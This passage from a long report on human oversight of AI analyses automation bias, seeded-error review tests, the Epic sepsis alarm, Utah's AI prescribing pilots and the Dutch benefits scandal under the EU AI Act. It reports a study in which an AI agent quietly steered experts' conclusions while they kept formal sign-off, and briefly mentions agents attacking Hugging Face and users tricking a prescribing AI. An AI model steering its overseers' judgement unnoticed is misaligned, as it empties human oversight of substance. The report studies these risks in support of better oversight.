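Already having an opinion gave participants only modest protection. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that participants who had taken a side changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Most also gave no sign of noticing its influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their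 own than the agent's. Six guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but nobody suspected that a coin flip was involved.

The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's lean on that question shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, all the coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw, but the 72-point effect on the main question is far too large for late registration to explain.

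The experts may not have done anything wrong. An analyst with no strong view loses little by going along with a competent colleague. Both options were reasonable and the agent made an honest case, so the trial doesn't show that these experts would have accepted a bad argument. Wright adds that the participants knew statistics but not farming, and that experienced farmers or board members might have been harder to persuade.

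It does show a danger that no single analyst could see. Suppose experts are evenly divided on a question and all start using the same model, which favors one answer. If they followed it as often as the participants did, 86% would choose that answer. Readers would take this for independent agreement among experts, when it came mostly from one model's bias. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts kept formal authority over every choice, but the agent had real authority over most of them.

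Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial to support their warning about formal sign-off at AI companies. The comparison seems fair, and if anything generous to the companies, because the analysts had the data and about an hour to examine it, while an executive who approves a launch from a summary has neither.

### When people and AI do better together

But in the same trial, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious errors of method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the agent made the work much sounder, even though it quietly settled most of the judgement calls.

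Even a reader with severe automation bias can gain from AI if it is right often enough. Take the inexperienced radiologists, who were right 79.7% of the time after a correct suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, their overall accuracy is

0.797(1 − *p*) + 0.198*p*

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would get 70% of cases right without help. They would do better with the AI as long as it was wrong less than about 16% of the time. At the study's error rate of 30%, their accuracy would fall to about 62%. Whether to give someone a biased but useful adviser therefore depends on these rates, which a hospital could measure on its own cases before it buys the system.

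The best results come from arrangements that use the strengths of both people and AI. *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* (2021) compared an AI system with ten radiologists on 663 ultrasound exams. Unlike the AI, the radiologists knew the patient's age and had the technologist's notes, such as where the patient had felt a lump. When the researchers averaged each radiologist's judgement with the AI's, false alarms fell by about 37% and no fewer cancers were detected. The radiologists judged the images without seeing the AI's opinion, so it couldn't bias them.

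A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women also provides evidence from real patients. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that mammography screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The AI helped direct human attention by scoring each exam for risk, with one radiologist reading the low-risk exams and two reading the high-risk ones. This is much better evidence than any of the laboratory studies, but it comes from a task with a long record of confirmed outcomes against which to test the software, and no comparable record exists for most military targets.

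*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. They can do this only if they make different mistakes and the person is willing to disagree with the AI.

### Better conditions for review

Extending a 20-second check would give reviewers time to look at the evidence but no reason to do so. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did change their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which had more hidden features or less time, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial had plenty of time and followed the agent anyway.

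Training probably works best when it covers the task itself. The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better than beginners did, and the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and less easily swayed. A course in AI did not stop bad advice from swaying the doctors in Pakistan. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically and verify the output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

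Independent information is harder to provide but probably more valuable. The Anthropic team proposed that the agent ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. This should help a little, although participants who had already taken a side still switched in most cases where the agent disagreed. The team's other proposal, that the agent present the strongest arguments for both options, seems more promising because it gives the reviewer grounds to disagree. For a decision to kill someone, the reviewer would also need intelligence that the system hadn't used.

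A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they judge independently of the first. If two reviewers work separately and each catches half of the errors, a quarter get through, or 925 of Lavender's supposed 3,700, compared with half, or 1,850, if the second reviewer just trusts the first. If both start from the same AI recommendation, the number will be somewhere between the two. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but a regulator can't tell from that requirement alone how independent a deployer's reviewers are.

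### Finding out how much a reviewer catches

An organisation rarely knows its own *r*, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. Seeded tests solve this problem by mixing known errors into the real work. Suppose that a laboratory plants 200 flawed code changes over a year and reviewers catch 60, so that *r* is about 0.3. In the same period they catch 90 real flaws. If real flaws are as hard to spot as planted ones, the number of real flaws that got past them is about

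90 × (1 − 0.3)/0.3 = 210

With 200 planted errors, sampling error could put *r* anywhere between about 0.24 and 0.36, so roughly 160 to 290 real flaws got through. That range is wide, but most organisations that rely on human approval can't estimate how many flaws they miss.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful. Reviewers tend to relax when a system seems almost always right, and regular planted errors prevent that impression. This would also raise *r* for real errors, though the benefit depends on keeping the planted ones hard to recognise and on having some consequence for failure. Clinical laboratories in the United States, for example, face sanctions if they don't take part in their version of these tests.

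The method's main weakness is that a laboratory can plant only the kinds of flaws it already knows about, and its reviewers may get good at finding exactly those. In targeting, the method is also dangerous, because someone could be killed if a planted name reached a pilot. An army could instead take closed cases in which later evidence showed that the system had marked the wrong person, and give them to reviewers in an exercise that looks like an ordinary shift.

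Seeded errors can't measure deference on questions where both answers are defensible, because there is no error to plant. The design of the Anthropic trial could measure it. A laboratory could choose at random which of two reasonable research plans its agents recommend, then count how often the staff who approve plans choose the recommended one. This would do little harm, since either plan would be acceptable. If the staff chose the recommended plan 86% of the time, the laboratory would know that its agents were making most of those choices, even if the staff could explain them well.

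## Medical AI with weak and strong safeguards: a sepsis alarm and an AI prescriber

Hospitals can measure an AI tool's error rate more easily than armies can, because they usually find out what happened to the patient. Yet hundreds of US hospitals adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had published a large test. An AI that prescribes acne cream in Utah has had much closer supervision, although acne is far less dangerous than sepsis.

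### What the sepsis alarm caught in Michigan

Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model turns data from a patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily examine it.

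Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

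A summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute, gives 2,552 stays with sepsis, of which the model missed 1,709, and alerts in 18% of all stays. The other counts follow from these:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Picking as many patients at random as the model flagged would have caught about 460 cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

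Doctors may still have noticed sepsis in the 1,709 patients the software missed, and they had already noticed it in many of the 843 it caught. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, and an alarm could have helped these patients most. There was about one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. Tuning matters, but if it only means choosing the score at which the alarm sounds, it trades missed cases against false alarms and can't improve the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis," but that the company's definition relied on billing codes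 and was too imprecise to help doctors.

### Why a model can do well at its maker and badly elsewhere

Billing codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alarm alerts her to what she already suspects. A test on old records can still count that alarm as a correct prediction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's.

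The review *Transforming sepsis management* notes that hospitals also differ in their patients, routines and data quality. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Even a model that ranks patients equally well everywhere will raise more false alarms where sepsis is rarer. If a share *p* of patients develop sepsis, and the model alerts on a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the share of alerts that are right is

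*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In Michigan, *s* was 0.33, *f* was 0.17 and *p* was 0.066, so 12% of alerts were correct. In a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, about 4% of the same model's alerts would be correct, which would give nurses good reason to start ignoring them.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and Currey's team then followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the sites fairly, they set each alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

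| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This is a real improvement over the original model, which scored lower at every one of the same sites, between 0.65 and 0.84. Wong was the first author of both the critical study and this one, so a friendlier evaluator doesn't explain the difference. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It typically warned between 1.4 and 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors.

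The last column of the table makes the results less impressive. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour for patients who have no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. If the alarm catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed an alarm.

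The alert thresholds vary enough to be dangerous. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have missed many patients whom a threshold of 14 would catch. The number of alerts is also still a problem, because staff have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Staff can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which means fewer interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

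The study did not measure whether the alarm saves lives. Nor does it show how well the new model works without local adjustment.

### Who tests these tools before patients depend on them

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias. By these figures, about a quarter of all US hospitals used predictive models without testing their accuracy locally, and more than a third used them without testing locally for bias.

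These are the hospitals' own reports, so they probably make the hospitals look somewhat better than they are. A "test" could be anything from a quick look at old records to a study like the one in Michigan. Most hospitals that used models got them from the supplier of their record system, and it is easy to assume that a product hundreds of other hospitals use has passed a test elsewhere.

News of bad results also spreads slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of those may have tested the original and found that it worked for their patients, since at least one outside test went well. When Wong and colleagues tested the new model for bias at the four health systems, they found no sign that it did disproportionately badly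 because of patients' age, sex, race or ethnicity.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines some medical AI before companies can sell it. It regulates products marketed to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. Software that reads scans or heart tracings usually falls under these rules. But a 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it doesn't analyse such images or signals and the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. Hospitals adopted the original Epic model without FDA review. In 2022 the agency said in guidance that software warning of sepsis is a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised a different company's AI tool for diagnosing sepsis.

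The exemption is reasonable for a program that reminds a doctor of a published guideline. It is harder to defend for a complicated model, because clinicians may not review the model's reasons even when they can, and they often follow wrong advice.

### How Utah came to let AI prescribe

A sepsis alarm only alerts a doctor, but state law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a company that wants its AI to prescribe has to ask for an exception. In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can grant one if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. Each exception covers one company and one use for up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice.

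Utah's first medical exception went to Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed that its AI agreed with human doctors in more than 99% of cases (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The American Medical Association warned that leaving out the physician put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the state medical board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years."

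The state let the pilot continue but tightened the process. The office now presents new proposals to a working group of the medical board and to outside clinicians. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. It also changed the rule for relaxing supervision. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, so prescriptions for blood pressure pills could have led to less supervision when its AI prescribed antidepressants. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs.

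After about three months, a doctor still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user could exploit by tricking the system. Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. The office's slides for the medical board nonetheless mention about 40 new proposals from other companies.

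### The acne prescriber

Nolla Health's AI came into use on 5 October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's, it writes new prescriptions. The patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

The software can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must also refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

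Supervision loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. | 8 weeks |
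| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample every month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person. | None given |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so the total before sampling begins may be 500 or 600. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between its AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any case it was supposed to refuse.

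The pilot has clearer rules for stopping than OpenAI had when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time, for any reason. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude its liability for physical harm.

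Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's powers. The federal exemption for software that advises professionals doesn't seem to cover an AI that analyses photographs and then prescribes by itself, so Nolla may need federal permission as well as Utah's.

### What a few hundred patients can reveal

If a harm strikes each patient with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* patients is

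1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

This assumes that somebody recognises the harm when it happens.

| How common the harm is | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

The early stages should therefore reveal common problems, such as an AI that regularly prescribes too strong a cream for sensitive skin. They will probably miss a problem that harms one patient in 1,000. Even if none of the first 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000.

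The first 100 patients provide even less evidence about harm than the table indicates, because two physicians will have corrected the AI's worst mistakes before they reach anyone. That stage is useful for measuring how often the physicians disagree with the AI, but 100 cases is a small sample for that too. If they agree in 95 of the 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%.

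Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. Two dermatologists can sensibly choose different creams, and a single missed skin cancer would matter more than 20 such disagreements. Room for harmless disagreement may be why Nolla's threshold is lower than that of Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, since whether to renew a prescription is closer to a yes-or-no question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. For acne, a better measure would be whether physicians disagree with the AI more often than they disagree with each other. The state has already made that comparison for Doctronic, with reassuring early results.

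Once sampling begins, each prescription has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If the AI writes *k* dangerous prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. This chance rises above 50% at seven dangerous prescriptions and reaches 90% at 22. Physicians also review every reported side effect, which should reveal most painful or obvious harms much sooner.

Both checks would miss some harms. A patient with another disease mistaken for acne may have no side effect to report, though Nolla's weekly check-ins should help if the skin doesn't improve. Antibiotic creams such as clindamycin can breed resistant bacteria, and no review of individual cases would show this resistance. A patient can also hide a pregnancy or lie about their age. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but testing on stored cases can't show how people will behave when they want a prescription.

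Money could also weaken the safeguards. Having two physicians review each prescription is hardly sustainable at $4.99 a month, so Nolla has a strong interest in reaching the sampling stage. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to a human. But a physician's time still costs Nolla money, so the state should watch for a falling referral rate as closely as it watches for side effects.

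For creams this mild, the stages seem adequate. They would be inadequate for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because the AI would probably pass the first two stages before anyone died. For such a drug, the state would have to require thousands of supervised cases or make a physician's approval permanently mandatory. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the programme to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The count of supervised cases should restart from zero for each of these, for the same reason that Doctronic now has to qualify separately in each group of drugs.

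### A staged start for a sepsis alarm

A hospital could introduce a sepsis alarm in stages too. It would first record the model's scores without showing them to anyone, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day during the 2021 study, so six weeks of this would have covered about 340 cases, enough to estimate the share the model caught to within about five percentage points. The hospital could have learned that the model missed about two-thirds of its sepsis cases before nurses had to respond to any alerts.

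The next stage would be to switch on the alarm in a few wards and check whether patients there got antibiotics sooner than patients elsewhere. Even an alarm that predicts sepsis well won't speed up treatment if it goes off when the doctor is already ordering antibiotics.

Small hospitals would struggle to do this alone. A hospital that sees one sepsis case a week would need more than six years to collect 340 cases. It could pool its results with similar hospitals, or Epic could organise the comparison and let outsiders check it. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger systems were more likely to test their models, so leaving testing to each hospital favours patients at richer hospitals.

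The silent stage has to come first, because an alarm is hard to remove once staff rely on it. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reported that Singh called for models that hospitals can easily test and turn off if they prove useless. Five years later, Wong and his co-authors wrote that ideally they would have compared the two versions by running both silently, but they couldn't because the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

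## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the European law on high-risk AI

Like the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis alarm, the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to decide which cases its staff should look at first, in this case claims for help with rent or childcare. Official records indicate that the model discriminated in choosing whom to check, and that laws, officials and judges then caused most of the harm in the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. People often describe the scandal more simply, as the story of an algorithm that accused innocent parents of fraud. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers systems like this one, but its main duties for them won't apply until December 2027.

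### How the model chose claims

The Netherlands covers between a third and 96% of childcare costs, depending on the family's income. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so families who received too much have to pay some back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month before it paid.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model then scored each new or changed claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the daycare centre. In principle, staff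 checked every claim that scored above 0.8.

One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The authority dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. Lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get a claim selected. The model did not use second nationalities, though staff looked these up in separate investigations of organised fraud.

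Another indicator was the age of the claimant's citizen service number. The office's own documentation gave its purpose as determining how long someone had been in the Netherlands. A government analysis from 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the people the model selected with everyone who received childcare benefit:

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected claimants | All claimants |
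|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Average monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

By these figures, the model was about six times as likely to select a claimant without Dutch nationality as one with it. The nationality indicator can't explain the whole difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways, such as income. According to the analysis, people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That is a reason to check poorer families more often, but not to check non-Dutch families more often than equally poor Dutch ones.

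People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the highest-scoring childcare claims after the office removed the nationality indicator. In one month of 2019, they accounted for 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims and less than 5% of the rest. The remaining indicators apparently picked out much the same people.

### What the caseworkers decided

The model selected claims for caseworkers to review but did not decide on benefits itself. The caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a claim's score and did not know why it had been selected. During the review, new claimants received nothing, and people who had changed an existing claim kept getting the old amount.

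Caseworkers applied the law strictly until the end of 2019. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, wrote that caseworkers could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or the parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. Suppose a mother received €10,000 and left €200 of her share unpaid. The strict rule could cost her the whole €10,000, whereas a proportionate correction might have cost her about €200.

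The office treated many such mistakes as fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), people with a fraud label who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence," which barred them from repaying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

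### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

Most victims were probably never selected by the model. The benefits office's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted more than 80,000 people whose rent or childcare claims the model had selected. About 5,500 of them are recognised victims of the scandal. Amnesty reported that 19,000 parents had received compensation of at least €30,000 by mid-2021. So the model selected at most 29% of the victims, and a smaller share if the number of victims has grown since.

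The study also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 selected through other checks, and found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's cases more harshly. Among childcare claimants, excluding a group that the researchers had chosen because they were victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected in other ways.

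The office has an interest in that conclusion, and its own staff recorded the data, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable. More importantly, the study didn't assess whether the decisions were right or whether the model had selected people fairly. Caseworkers marked 39% of the childcare cases the model selected for manual checks of all future changes, compared with 31% of the others, so being selected once could lead to more checks.

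The model and the rules multiplied each other's effects. If *s* is the chance that someone checks a parent's claim and *L* is what the parent loses when the check finds a small mistake, the expected loss is

*s* × *L*

The model made *s* about six times as high for people without Dutch nationality. In the example of the unpaid €200, the strict rule made *L* 50 times as high. An unbiased model would have distributed financial ruin more evenly across nationalities without reducing it much. With proportionate rules, a biased model would still have been unlawful, but a check would usually have led to a modest bill.

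Officials also used the model's scores more widely than parliament had been told. Fraud screeners added them to their assessments, and the office used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. The junior minister called this worrying and corrected an earlier statement that investigators of organised fraud had not used the model. An outside review found that sharing scores with partner agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

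The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concludes that lawmakers passed bad laws, officials broke the law and administrative courts ignored consequences they knew about. The government made things worse by expecting fraud checks to pay for themselves out of the benefits they recovered. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony to the inquiry that these "were not automated decisions" and that someone had made them on purpose.

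Politicians had set the goal of fighting fraud. The model selected people for checks, and caseworkers made and authorised the decisions. Judges were supposed to review those decisions but mostly deferred to the office. The office's managers could have stopped the model at any time, but they did not stop it for good until July 2020, more than three years after the first complaint to the regulator.

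### How it came to light

People outside the tax authority found the problem. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that officials kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A daycare centre in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all with foreign roots, had lost their benefit, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, which summarised reporting by RTL Nieuws and Trouw.

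The regulator received its first tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it in writing that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. The head of the benefits office withdrew this statement in April 2019. The regulator had started by investigating second nationalities, which the model didn't use, and broadened its investigation only after visiting the office. Without that visit, the model's nationality indicator might have stayed hidden for longer.

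A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" (translated by DutchNews.nl, 2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, including the one in the model (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The fine came three years after the office had removed the indicator, and the minister accepted the findings.

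### The same model under the AI Act

If the tax authority built and used this model today, and the AI Act's high-risk duties already applied, it would have the duties of both a developer (a "provider" in the Act) and a deployer.

The model would probably count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate them automatically. The Dutch regulator found that the model did this, so the office probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that the model only chose which claims to check. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classification. Classifying the model as high-risk would not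 in itself reveal its faults, but it would make the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks to fundamental rights and risks from foreseeable misuse. Under this duty, the office might have noticed the danger that fraud teams would reuse the scores. The duty would have been less likely to lead to the removal of the nationality indicator, which the office had added because of what earlier checks had found. Staff who thought that nationality predicted errors could have recorded it as a justified choice. The duty also would not have covered the recovery rules, because it applies only to risks that developers can reduce through the system's design or technical information for its users.

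The rules on data quality would have been the most likely to catch the discrimination. They require developers to look for biases in their training data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. Comparing selected claimants with all claimants, as the government did in 2022, would have revealed the pattern within a few months of the model's launch. The inquiry found that the office had made no statistical correction for bias.

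A model can learn a false pattern even from accurate records. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each have mistakes in 10% of their claims. Officials check 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, so they find 30 mistakes in one and 5 in the other. If every unchecked claim counts as correct in the training data, the first group will look six times as error-prone as the second. The model will then send more of the first group to be checked, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the difference. Checking some claims at random can break this loop, and the 2022 analysis also recommends it.

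Testing for ethnic bias can require sensitive data that an agency wouldn't otherwise be allowed to process. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments to the Act widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

Article 14 requires human overseers who can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The Dutch office would probably not have met this requirement, since its caseworkers couldn't see the reasons for a score. But showing them the reasons would probably not have exposed the discrimination, because each caseworker saw individual files and the pattern appeared only across thousands of them.

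Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the selected claims, mainly because they applied the law as their managers wanted, not because they trusted the model blindly. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the model was good at finding errors, because nobody can tell without knowing how many random claims would have had the same result. Giving caseworkers some random claims, without telling them which ones, would have made it possible to measure the model's accuracy and given them less reason to assume that every file was suspicious.

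Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, and anyone affected by a decision based on its output can ask for an explanation. Under these rules, parents, journalists and lawyers would probably have known about the model years earlier. Logs kept for only six months would have been little help to an investigation that started four years after the launch, but developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

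Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights. It has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain. Amnesty found that the Dutch authority had made no such assessment of its model. Of the law's duties, this one comes closest to covering the recovery rules, because to describe the harm honestly, the authority would have to say what happens to a parent whom the model selects and who has made a small mistake.

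But an assessment probably wouldn't have stopped the office. The same managers who favoured strict enforcement would have written it. The office would have had to notify a supervisory authority of the result, but wouldn't have needed its permission. Parliament and the courts also supported the strict rules at the time. The assessment would at least have left a document for critics to find. The office seems to have learned from the scandal. In 2024 it was piloting a new model for rent benefit and planned to complete a human rights assessment before using the model regularly.

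Developers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of establishing that their system caused the incident or probably did. Reporting would have been the weakest safeguard in the Dutch case, because the office didn't believe it was doing anything wrong and gave the regulator a false answer when asked. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found no public evidence of incident reporting in 83% of the AI failures they considered serious enough to require it. The figure shows that the public learns little about incident reporting, but it doesn't measure how often anyone broke the law, because they coded news accounts by keyword and many of the failures happened outside Europe or before the Act.

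Honest compliance with all these duties would probably have ended the discriminatory selection within a year or two. It would have done much less for a Dutch parent who had left €200 unpaid and whose file reached a caseworker by a route other than that selection.

### The office as its own examiner

The law relies heavily on honest self-assessment. For most systems in Annex III, including those that deal with benefits, the developer checks its own compliance and declares that the system meets the requirements. No outside body has to examine it first. Under these rules, the Dutch tax authority would have built the model, certified it, used it and assessed its effects on claimants' rights.

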